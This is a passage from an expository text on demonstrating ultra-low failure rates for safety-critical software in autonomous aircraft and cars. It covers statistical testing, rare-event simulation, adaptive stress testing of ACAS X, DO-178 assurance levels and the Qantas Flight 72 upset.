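Flight control belongs in the top row, and its designers cannot slow it down to make testing easier. Butler and Finelli also thought the lower rows too optimistic, because a system that receives inputs less often usually does more work on each one. The tester must also check each answer, which can take longer than producing it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives an example from the UK's defence research laboratory. One processor core could run a control algorithm about a million times a second, but only 320 times a second when the test oracle checked the answers.

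Even so, 320 tests a second is enough for some purposes. At that speed, one core would need four hours to complete the 4.6 million failure-free tests that support a failure probability of one in a million per demand, at 99% confidence. Ashmore notes that for software that runs continuously, the same calculation gives 4.6 million hours of failure-free operation to support a rate of one failure in a million hours.

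The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, partly because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the software met this requirement. The original requirement had been one in 10,000. According to Littlewood, experts judged that the evidence available at licensing supported only one in 1,000, and a second look at the plant's safety case showed that this was enough.

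Some of an airline pilot's decisions are also rare. Suppose that an autonomous airliner has to choose a diversion airport once in 1,000 flight hours, and that a bad choice would be catastrophic. It would meet the target if no more than one choice in a million was bad, and 3 million good choices in a row would show this with 95% confidence. A computer might make those choices in days, but at ten minutes each, captains would need 500,000 hours to judge them, or a year's work for 250 captains. That would be expensive but possible, unlike a 1,000-year flight test. The captains would have to agree on what counts as a bad choice, and the 3 million situations would have to resemble those that arise in service.

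### Starting from ignorance

A confidence level describes how often the test would catch a bad system, but a regulator would rather know how likely this particular system is to fail. An analyst can calculate that directly with Bayesian statistics, but must first supply a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate before the test results are counted. The results then raise the probability of some rates and lower that of others.

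Littlewood and Strigini looked for a prior that would represent knowing nothing, and used one that treats every failure rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, high rates have become much less likely, since each rate λ now has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all the rates, with these weights, gives a simple formula:

chance of surviving t more hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

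When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. It would need to have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of running for another billion.

The formula also applies to a whole fleet. In the earlier example, 1,000 aircraft that just meet the one-in-a-billion target have roughly a 90% chance of flying their lifetime total of 100 million hours without a given catastrophic condition occurring. An analyst who starts from ignorance could assign the same 90% chance only after the aircraft had flown 900 million hours without the condition occurring, which is nine fleet lifetimes.

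With this prior, the Bayesian calculation also gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, in agreement with the classical result. If the system failed once during the test and was not repaired, its chance of running another t₀ hours without failure would fall from a half to a quarter.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is unrealistic, because engineers always know something about a system they have built. A more favourable prior shortens the test, but in their example an analyst had to believe beforehand that the system had about a 46% chance of running a million hours without failure for 1,000 failure-free hours to raise that chance to 50%.

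### Conditions the tests must meet

All these results rest on several conditions, and a test that breaks one of them can be worth much less than its hours suggest.

**The tests must follow the operational profile.** Suppose 1% of an airline's flight hours involve severe icing, and the test aircraft always avoid it. If the software fails once in every 10,000 hours of icing, it fails once in every million hours of service overall, but the test aircraft could fly 3 billion hours without revealing the failure.

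**The tests must be independent.** A thousand simulated flights through the same recorded storm provide much less information than flights through a thousand different storms. The length of each test also matters. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that any copy will run for two hours. The natural test for an airliner is therefore a whole flight, starting when the crew or ground staff would switch on the computers.

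**The oracle must detect every failure.** If it detects only half of them, the true limit is 6/T instead of 3/T. Ladkin (2016), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, adds that the logs must contain no masked failures, which stay hidden because another part of the system compensates for them. In today's airliners, pilots do much of the compensating, so a failure-free record with pilots on board may hide failures that would matter without them.

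**The software must stay the same.** Manufacturers of autonomous vehicles may update their software every week, and Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that each update could invalidate the experience collected before it. Any change in the surroundings could do the same, and airports, traffic and radio equipment would all change over the decades needed to log 3 billion hours.

Faster computers allow more tests, but these conditions still apply. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that engineers could now run very large numbers of tests on emulators, which are programs that imitate the real hardware. The main doubt is then whether the emulator and the oracle can be trusted.

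### Whether software has a failure rate at all

Some engineers object to estimating a failure rate for software at all, because a program doesn't corrode or crack as metal does, and always does the same thing when given the same input in the same state. Daniels and Tudor, two British software engineers, think a program's reliability is either 1 or 0. DO-178C, the current version of the guidance for airborne software, also assigns no failure rate to software, because its writers did not trust the available methods of estimating one.

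Littlewood replies that software behaves predictably only once the triggering input has arrived, and nobody knows when that will be. Weather, traffic and equipment faults reach an aircraft at irregular times, so the failures they trigger are irregular too. This seems right, because a passenger who knows that a crash would be repeatable still doesn't know how often the aircraft will crash.

Daniels and Tudor make a better argument with examples that challenge the assumption that the chance of failure stays constant. One is a program that adds 1 to a counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter passes 65,535. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that these runs were not valid trials, because every trial has to start from the same defined state, with the memory reset, so that earlier runs cannot affect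 it.

Their other example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without trouble and fails on the next leap day. Daniels and Tudor say the clean record would have created high confidence that the program was correct. The 3/T rule supports only the weaker claim that the program fails no more than once in 11,700 hours on average. That claim is true, because the program fails about once in 35,000 hours.

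The problem is worse if the hours come from a fleet. A thousand copies running for the same four years would log 35 million failure-free hours, and the rule would give a limit of one failure in 11.7 million hours. But all thousand would fail on 29 February 2020, because they shared a calendar and their hours were therefore not independent. Ladkin answers that the date is one of the program's inputs and the tests had not sampled it properly. Littlewood and Strigini likewise call this a textbook mistake in using the method rather than a fault in the method. To avoid the mistake, though, the tester has to realise that the date matters. Engineers can probably list everything that matters for a reactor shutdown system with one input signal and decades of operating records. They are much more likely to miss something for an aircraft that has to interpret radio calls, weather and the behaviour of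 other traffic.

Refusing to estimate a failure rate for software can also misdirect safety work. Ashmore describes a small system that fails if one mechanical part fails, or if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail. The single part has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². If analysts enter a token value such as 10⁻³¹ for the software, the single part appears to cause nearly all the risk, and they will focus on improving it. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, joint failure of the software and its backup contributes 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as the single part.

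The two camps agree that testing before service cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they disagree about what to do next. Daniels and Tudor would rely on careful development and mathematical proof, citing nearly 30 years of safe service by software developed under DO-178B and its successor. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this appeal to past service is itself a statistical argument, presented without the statistical analysis needed to support it.

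### No fixed limit

Littlewood and Strigini showed how much failure-free operation is needed to support a claimed failure probability at a given level of confidence, and left readers to judge whether that much was practical. Other writers often credit them with showing that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, but in their 2011 article they deny having set any such limit. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it. They call it absurd to claim that one limit applies to both a reactor protection system, which may need only a few lines of code and no operating system, and air traffic control, which depends on a huge network of interacting computers.

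They would now put more emphasis on confidence, and would describe any demonstration by two numbers, the claimed failure rate and the confidence that the evidence supports. The same 30 million failure-free hours support a rate of 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence, but a rate of 10⁻⁹ with only 3%. A regulator can then see how far short the evidence falls, and decide openly whether to accept the risk.

Self-driving cars would need far less testing than an airliner because their safety target is less strict. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. This is the 3/T rule with miles in place of hours. At RAND's assumed average of 25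 miles an hour, the distance would take 11 million hours, about 1/270 of the time the airliner needs. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years.

| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
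| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The lower rows allow for failures during the test, which Kalra and Paddock think is more realistic. To know the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to wait for about 96 deaths. If the cars were 20% better than human drivers, a hundred of them would have to drive for about 500 years to have an 80% chance of showing it, or nearly 10,000 years if they were only 5% better.

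In December 2025, safety specialists argued in a mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, about whether this calculation was out of date. One participant asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Koopman objected that the safety record of human drivers is hard to establish, which lets companies choose a flattering comparison. Ladkin (2025) thought that the calculation still held and that a Bayesian version would give similar answers. The larger fleet could cover the required miles, but only by driving on public roads before anyone knows whether the cars are safe enough.

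The same would be true of an airliner that had to match today's accident record instead of the one-in-a-billion target. That record is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour, so under the 3/T rule the airliner would need 40 million hours without a fatal accident. A fleet of 1,000 autonomous airliners would take 13 years to fly them. If regulators wanted proof that the new aircraft were 20% safer than the old, the same fleet would have to fly about 1.6 billion hours by Kalra and Paddock's formula, which would take 550 years.

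## Estimating rare failures by simulation and search

Engineers can simulate dangerous conditions far more often than an aircraft would meet them in service, and they can run thousands of simulations at once. They use these simulations to estimate failure rates too low to observe in flight and to search for failures directly. The best methods need a million times fewer runs than plain random simulation, but the results are only as accurate as the model of the aircraft, its surroundings and the other traffic.

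### The cost of plain random simulation

In Monte Carlo simulation, the simplest method, engineers draw flights at random from the operational profile, run them and count the failures. If each run has a small chance p of failing, N runs produce about pN failures, and the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(pN) of its value. For a standard error of 10%, pN has to be 100, so

N = 100 ÷ p.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in another form, with 10^(r+2) runs needed to estimate a probability of 10^(−r). Measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour therefore takes 10¹¹ simulated hours. The 3/T rule requires only 3 billion hours because it sets an upper limit on the rate without measuring it.

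If one processor could simulate a flight hour in one second, it would take about 3,200 years to simulate 10¹¹ hours. With 10,000 processors, it would take about four months, which is expensive but possible. A simulation detailed enough to include camera images and radio calls would probably run much more slowly, and engineers would have to rerun it whenever the software changed.

They can avoid most of this effort by simulating only the part of a flight where the failure could happen. A collision-avoidance system, for example, matters mainly in the last minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. Researchers built the U.S. model from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the country. One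 part of the model generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another generates their movements from moment to moment.

Engineers used such encounters to compare TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners have carried since the 1990s, with ACAS X, its designated replacement. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports results for one set of about 6 million encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision per encounter was 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X. With 6 million random encounters, probabilities of this size can be estimated with a relative standard error of about 3%. To convert them into rates per flight hour, an analyst also has to know how often encounters happen.

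### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in service, then corrects for the difference. Suppose that severe icing is present in one flight hour in 1,000 and that an airspeed sensor is blocked, independently, in one hour in 10,000. The software copes with either problem alone but fails in 1% of the hours that have both. Its failure rate is

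10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The engineers know how common icing and blocked sensors are, but they don't know about the 1%. They set the simulator so that half the runs have icing and half, independently, have a blocked sensor. They then weight each run by the probability of its conditions in service divided by their probability in the simulator.

| Conditions | Share of hours in service | Share of simulated hours | Weight |
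|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | about 99.9% | 25% | about 4 |
| Icing only | about 0.1% | 25% | about 0.004 |
| Blocked sensor only | about 0.01% | 25% | about 0.0004 |
| Both | 0.00001% | 25% | 0.0000004 |

Of 40,000 runs, about 10,000 have both problems and about 100 of those fail. The engineers add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs:

100 × (4 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 40,000 = 10⁻⁹.

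With 100 failures, the standard error is about 10%, so 40,000 runs have done the work of 10¹¹.

The saving depends on the engineers correctly guessing which conditions matter. Suppose the software also fails at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour because radio interference corrupts its position during a turn, and the simulator does not include radio interference. The true failure rate is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, eleven times the estimate, but the 40,000 runs will still give 10⁻⁹ with a standard error of 10%, because a failure mode that is never sampled affects neither the estimate nor its stated error. Adding interference to the simulator at its natural frequency would hardly help, because the chance of seeing that failure in 40,000 runs would be about one in 2,500.

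Engineers can let an algorithm choose which conditions to simulate. In the cross-entropy method, which Katz and colleagues recommend for this purpose, the algorithm runs a batch of simulations, shifts the sampling towards the conditions that came closest to failure, and repeats. But it may settle on one kind of failure and miss another. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) found that general-purpose algorithms could dangerously underestimate the probability of failure when nobody could analyse the system's internal logic. Published demonstrations also tend to cover failures far more likely than aviation's target allows. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), for instance, reports accurate estimates for probabilities between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵.

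### Splitting a rare event into stages

Simulations can also reach a rare event in steps. Engineers choose a series of stages, such as two aircraft coming within 5 km of each other, then 3 km, then 2 km, down to a collision. They run simulations from the start and save the state of each one that reaches the first stage. They then restart many copies from those states, with fresh random events, and record what fraction reaches the second stage. They repeat this for each later stage, and the estimated probability of a collision is the product of the fractions from all the stages.

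If there are nine stages and a tenth of the runs get through each, the product of those fractions is 10⁻⁹. About 8,100 runs per stage, or 73,000 in all, would give a relative standard error of 10% if the runs were independent. In practice engineers need more runs, because copies restarted from the same point resemble each other. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies this method to faults in networks, and researchers have also used it on self-driving cars. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of such work, practitioners said they already used similar techniques but that scenarios with very many variables were a key limitation.

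Splitting also needs a measure of how close each run is to failing. Distance works for collisions, but many software faults have no obvious equivalent. The traffic-warning program described earlier, for example, divides by zero only when two speeds are exactly equal. Engineers can't define stages that lead towards that fault unless they already know to look at the difference between the speeds.

Extreme-value extrapolation has the same weakness. Analysts fit a curve to the closest calls on record and extend it to accidents they have not observed. Suppose that, in a million flight hours, aircraft pass within 1,000 metres of each other 1,000 times, within 800 metres 100 times and within 600 metres ten times. Each 200 metres cuts the count by a factor of ten, so continuing the trend to zero gives 0.01 collisions per million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. If each of the last three steps cut the count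 by only a factor of five, the answer would be 8 × 10⁻⁸, and analysts could not tell from the records which was right. The method also assumes that collisions are closer versions of ordinary near misses, but two aircraft with faulty altimeters could collide without contributing to the trend.

### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Engineers can also search for failures instead of estimating their rate. Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to find the *most likely* sequence of events that ends in failure. Finding just any failure is not enough, because almost every system has some that nobody could prevent. They give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment.

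A search algorithm controls the random events in the simulator, such as gusts or the manoeuvres of other aircraft, and receives a score for each run:

- If the run ends in a failure, the score includes a fixed bonus.
- If it does not, the score includes a penalty equal to the miss distance, so a closer call scores better.
- At every time step, the score also includes the logarithm of the probability of the events chosen.

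Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest. The algorithm tries many sequences, returning more often to opening steps that have scored well but also trying some it has explored less. It controls only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator and can return to an earlier point by replaying the same seeds, so it doesn't need access to the software's internals.

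Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when a collision threatens. In the simulations, every aircraft carried the same system. The pilots followed every instruction perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for each later one. The algorithm chose how they flew when they had no instruction to follow, and it controlled their turns throughout. In two further experiments, it ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and looked for cases in which only one failed.

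| Search | Starting situations | Situations in which the search found a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 18 |
| Three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

Plain Monte Carlo simulation, given the same computing time on the two-aircraft problem, found no near mid-air collisions.

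Most of the failures needed several unlucky events. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction, or suddenly climbed or dived towards passing traffic. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and the most useful finding came from searches with three aircraft. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and then identical instructions, so they closed on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it for both systems.

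Newer searches use language models to propose situations. In Hodge, Paterson and Alexander's *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), one model writes scenarios from the system's requirements and a second criticises them. The framework then runs the scenarios in a simulator and uses the results to produce variations on the most revealing ones. This may find situations that no engineer had listed, but only if the simulator can represent them.

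### Finding a failure does not give its rate

Lee and colleagues started each search from a situation likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and the algorithm tried about 2,000 sequences to find the worst. The 18 near mid-air collisions in 100 searches therefore do not mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters. They also point out that a search may find nothing because there is no failure or because the algorithm missed it. Searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026).

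Repairing the fault does not tell engineers the failure rate either. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the example of an airliner's terrain-warning system to point out that engineers may still have to show that the repaired program fails rarely enough, and that they cannot show this by searching for another failure and finding none.

A count of failures can also overstate how many different failures a search has found. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a test generator for self-driving cars that produced 52 accidents, only four of them distinct. The other 48 repeated those four situations with irrelevant objects added.

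### Whether passing hard tests implies passing easy ones

Littlewood and Strigini had warned that software that passes the hardest tests may still fail easier ones. If passing the hardest tests were enough, testers could avoid much of this work, for example by landing an airliner in the strongest permitted crosswind and skipping the lighter winds. In July 2025, Li and colleagues reported an experiment that checked eight open-source driving systems for such failures.

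To compare the difficulty of tests without relying on anyone's opinion, Li and colleagues called one test harder than another if every safe response to the harder test would also be safe in the easier one. In their simulations, the car under test had to cross or join the path of a vehicle with priority, which approached at the speed limit, and then stop behind a stationary vehicle. Moving either vehicle farther away made the test easier, because it left more time or more room to brake. The researchers varied both distances in merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection.

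Five of the eight systems passed a test and then had a safety failure in an easier one. In the situations where these failures occurred, they made up 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests. All four end-to-end machine learning systems had them, but only one of the four modular systems did. That system, Apollo, also waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of merging tests, although it had gone ahead in harder ones.

The experiment also showed that a successful test did not cover even the situations that the car passed through during the test. A car braking from 30 metres per second passes through 27.5 metres per second on the way, but when Apollo started at 27.5, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it had needed from that speed during the longer manoeuvre. Seven of the eight systems had this kind of inconsistency in braking, and all eight had it in acceleration. Li and colleagues say that designers could remove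 the inconsistency by calculating each movement from only the current state of the car and its surroundings.

These are open-source driving systems, not certified flight software, so the percentages are weak evidence about an airliner. They do show that engineers cannot simply assume that a system that handles hard cases will also handle easier ones. Li and colleagues recommend designing systems so that this assumption holds, though they find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee it for end-to-end machine learning.

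### Putting statistics back into scenario-based tests

Developers of self-driving cars rely heavily on scenario-based testing, in which they choose difficult situations instead of waiting for them to occur. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that, under current practice, developers cannot determine when to stop testing or how much risk remains. The paper estimates the risk by multiplying the failure probability in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs in service, then adding up the results.

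Suppose an autonomous airliner fails in one of every 100 landings in freezing rain and one of every 100,000 ordinary landings. If one landing in 10,000 involves freezing rain, freezing rain accounts for 10⁻⁶ failures per landing and ordinary conditions account for about 10⁻⁵. Testers who concentrated on freezing rain would find failures quickly, but fixing those failures would leave most of the risk.

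Zhao and colleagues also compared the two approaches as ways of finding faults. Suppose that a fault affects only one of 100 scenario types and causes a failure in 1% of tests of that type. If 10,000 tests are divided equally among the types, that type gets 100, which have a 63% chance of revealing the fault. If the type makes up 0.01% of real operation, 10,000 tests drawn from the operational profile would have only a 1% chance of revealing it. But if the type makes up 20%, tests drawn from the profile would be almost certain to reveal it. Neither approach is always better, and to choose between them testers need some idea of both the profile and where the faults are.

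### What the simulator, profile and oracle leave out

Every estimate from simulation assumes that the simulator behaves like the real world. In the ACAS X searches, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 62 when both aircraft carried it and both crews followed it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. A simulator whose pilots always obey TCAS would never produce that accident, however many times it was run. Simulators can also overestimate a risk. The ACAS X simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful, so Lee and colleagues thought that sudden manoeuvres were even rarer in reality than in their model.

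Simulators also limit which accidents engineers can study. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started with 1,911 reports of crashes involving self-driving vehicles but kept only 235 for building test scenarios, because they included only vehicle movements that their simulator could easily reproduce. The reports still supplied details, such as roadworks, that standard test templates omit.

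The assumed operational profile can change the estimate just as much. ACAS X had 17% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS in one set of simulated encounters and 54% fewer in another. For an autonomous airliner, the profile would also have to include how controllers and other pilots respond to an airliner with no pilot on board, and no one has records of that.

For a near mid-air collision, the oracle only has to measure two distances. Deciding whether the system was at fault is harder. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 simulated car accidents, of which 151 were the fault of other vehicles. An oracle can also be too generous. A car can pass a merging test without ever noticing the other vehicle if the two happen not to meet.

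### Checking simulators against real flights

During the development of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the team flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and used the data to correct and validate its simulators. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations then led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft. Since then, the system has also broadcast by radio each instruction it gives a pilot, so researchers and regulators can look for problems in service.

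These checks are valuable, but the scripted flights had to keep the aircraft safely apart, so they could not test the simulator's accuracy in the last moments before a collision. There were also few of these flights. Even if 279 randomly chosen encounters had all matched the simulator, the 3/T rule would show only that the simulator was wrong in no more than about 1% of encounters.

Zhao and colleagues propose a formal check of a simulator's accuracy and illustrate it with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data support only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator, get 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, and narrowly reach 95%. With 50,000 further runs, they estimate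 the near-miss rate at 2.83%, give or take 0.15 points. That margin covers only the randomness of the simulated runs, so the simulator could still be wrong by up to the two points that the check allowed.

The check works because near misses are common in the example. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, both the real tests and an equally small set of simulated ones would almost certainly contain no failures, so they would agree even if the simulator's failure rate was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Zhao and colleagues therefore want engineers to combine such comparisons with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its developers built it.

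## Adding evidence that testing cannot give: process, redundancy, proof and monitors

Airliners already depend on software whose failure could destroy them, although nobody has shown by testing that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators instead consider what each failure would do to the aircraft, how carefully the developers worked, what backs up each part, and occasionally a mathematical proof. Airliners approved in this way have an excellent record, though the process has missed some faults in their flight-control software. Pilots are the last backup and the hardest part to replace, because whatever takes over from a failed system has to fly the aircraft to a runway.

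### From failure conditions to assurance levels

The analysis starts with functions such as flight control, navigation and fuel management. Following ARP4761, an industry guide to safety assessment, engineers work out what would happen if each function were lost, worked incorrectly or acted when it should not. Rushby notes that the last two are often more serious than a loss. An autopilot that stops working gives the crew more work, but one that wrongly pushes the nose down can injure people. A companion guide, ARP4754A, revised in 2023 as ARP4754B, covers how engineers change the design in response, for instance by adding a backup. They repeat the analysis for smaller and smaller subsystems until they reach components that they no longer analyse internally for safety. They then write requirements that each of these components must meet.

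Engineers use fault trees to calculate the probabilities. A fault tree starts from a failure condition and works down to the part failures that could cause it. An "and" joins failures that must all happen, and an "or" joins failures any one of which is enough. Probabilities multiply at an "and" and, when they are small, add at an "or".

Suppose an aircraft loses pitch control only if both of its control channels fail, and a channel fails if either its computer or its power supply does. If each of these four parts fails once in 100,000 hours, each channel fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The chance of losing both in the same hour is

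(2 × 10⁻⁵) × (2 × 10⁻⁵) = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which meets the target. If a designer saves weight by running both channels from one power supply, that supply alone can cause the catastrophe, and the probability rises to about 10⁻⁵, or 25,000 times as much.

If both computers run the same program, a fault in it would have the same effect as a failure of the shared power supply. It belongs at the same place in the tree, but nobody has a number to put there. Engineers therefore give the software a design assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The table shows how many objectives developers had to meet at each level under DO-178B.

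| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | 57 | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | 28 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

At Level A, developers must write detailed requirements, trace each one to its code and tests, and keep every document under version control. They must test the finished machine code, partly because the compiler might have introduced mistakes. People outside the development team must do some of the checks. Specialists approved by the FAA but employed by the manufacturers review the work at set stages. Rushby concedes that this can look like a fox guarding a henhouse, but says these reviewers may know the system better than outsiders would. DO-178C, which followed in 2012, keeps the same structure and adds supplements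 on newer methods, including mathematical proof.

None of the objectives is a failure rate, and a Level A program differs from a Level C program only in how much evidence there is that it is correct. The failure rate limit for catastrophic conditions is 10,000 times lower than the limit for major conditions, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a failure rate that much lower.

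### How much the process is worth

Littlewood and Strigini had little confidence in this arrangement. They summarised the position behind DO-178B as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some people called this summary a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and that the industry has collected little hard evidence of how much it helps. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, a general industrial standard with a similar scheme of levels, still couldn't agree on what meeting a given level implies about a system's dependability.

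Rushby's answer, which builds on earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and Antonia Bertolino, is that the process supports a different claim, that the software is perfect and will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, but careful work can make it more likely. The chance of failure is then at most

P(imperfect) × P(fails, given that it is imperfect),

because a perfect program contributes nothing.

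Regulators in different industries rely on the two factors differently. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, set the first factor to 1, and ask for enough testing to show that the second is below 10⁻³. If they gave the development process enough credit to put the first factor at 10⁻¹, testing the second to 10⁻² would support the same claim. Aviation regulators in effect set the second factor to 1, so the first, the probability of imperfection, must meet the whole safety target by itself. Taken literally, this means that a Level A program developed under DO-178B has only about a one in a billion chance of being imperfect.

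Rushby doesn't believe that. Several incidents had involved software with far less than a billion hours of use, which suggested an overall failure rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft heavily, though they claim no credit for this under DO-178B, and Rushby thinks such testing could plausibly bring the second factor below 10⁻³. The process would then be contributing only about 10⁻⁴, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. These are rough guesses, but they change the question from whether the process is sufficient to what number should be assigned to it.

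Even a modest probability of perfection is valuable over a long service life. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, gives the chance of surviving n hours without failure as

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ,

where p is the probability that the software has no faults and f is its chance of failing in an hour if it has some. The first term does not shrink as n grows. With p = 0.9, the chance of getting through the whole life of the fleet is at least 90%, however many hours the fleet flies. An analyst starting from ignorance needed 900 million failure-free hours to reach 90% for a fleet that would fly 100 million.

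But if regulators approved ten aircraft types on this basis, they should expect one of them to have faults, and its passengers' safety would depend on the faults being rare. Rushby cites a result showing that, even in the least favourable case, with p at 0.9 or higher, the second term gives useful extra assurance if the system has already run without failure for about a tenth of the period in question. A claim about a billion hours would still need 100 million hours of failure-free operation, a thirtieth of what the 3/T rule requires.

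The weak point is that p comes from judgment. The best evidence for a high value is that airliners have flown for decades with very few accidents involving software. When Rushby wrote about DO-178B in 2011, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error, a record that ended with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Software had also prevented many accidents. Enhanced ground-proximity warning systems had largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had once caused half of all aviation deaths.

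Rushby attributes the safety record of conventional airliners to other factors as well as DO-178B. Investigators study every accident, new airliners resemble old ones, designs change slowly, and a few experienced companies do most of the work. An autonomous airliner would bring a large change all at once, so its developers could not simply assume the value of p that the record supports for conventional airliners.

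### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which supply other systems with measurements such as speed, height and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). At 12:40 one of the three began sending brief wrong values, called spikes, while the other two worked normally. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots received a stream of warnings, most of them false.

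Two minutes later, the flight-control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft nose-down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw people against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, and the ATSB found that they were much more likely to be injured.

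The computers received three readings of the angle of attack and were designed to handle an error in one of them. When one reading jumped away from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the live data. This worked for a single spike. But if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as valid and acted to prevent a stall that was not happening. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

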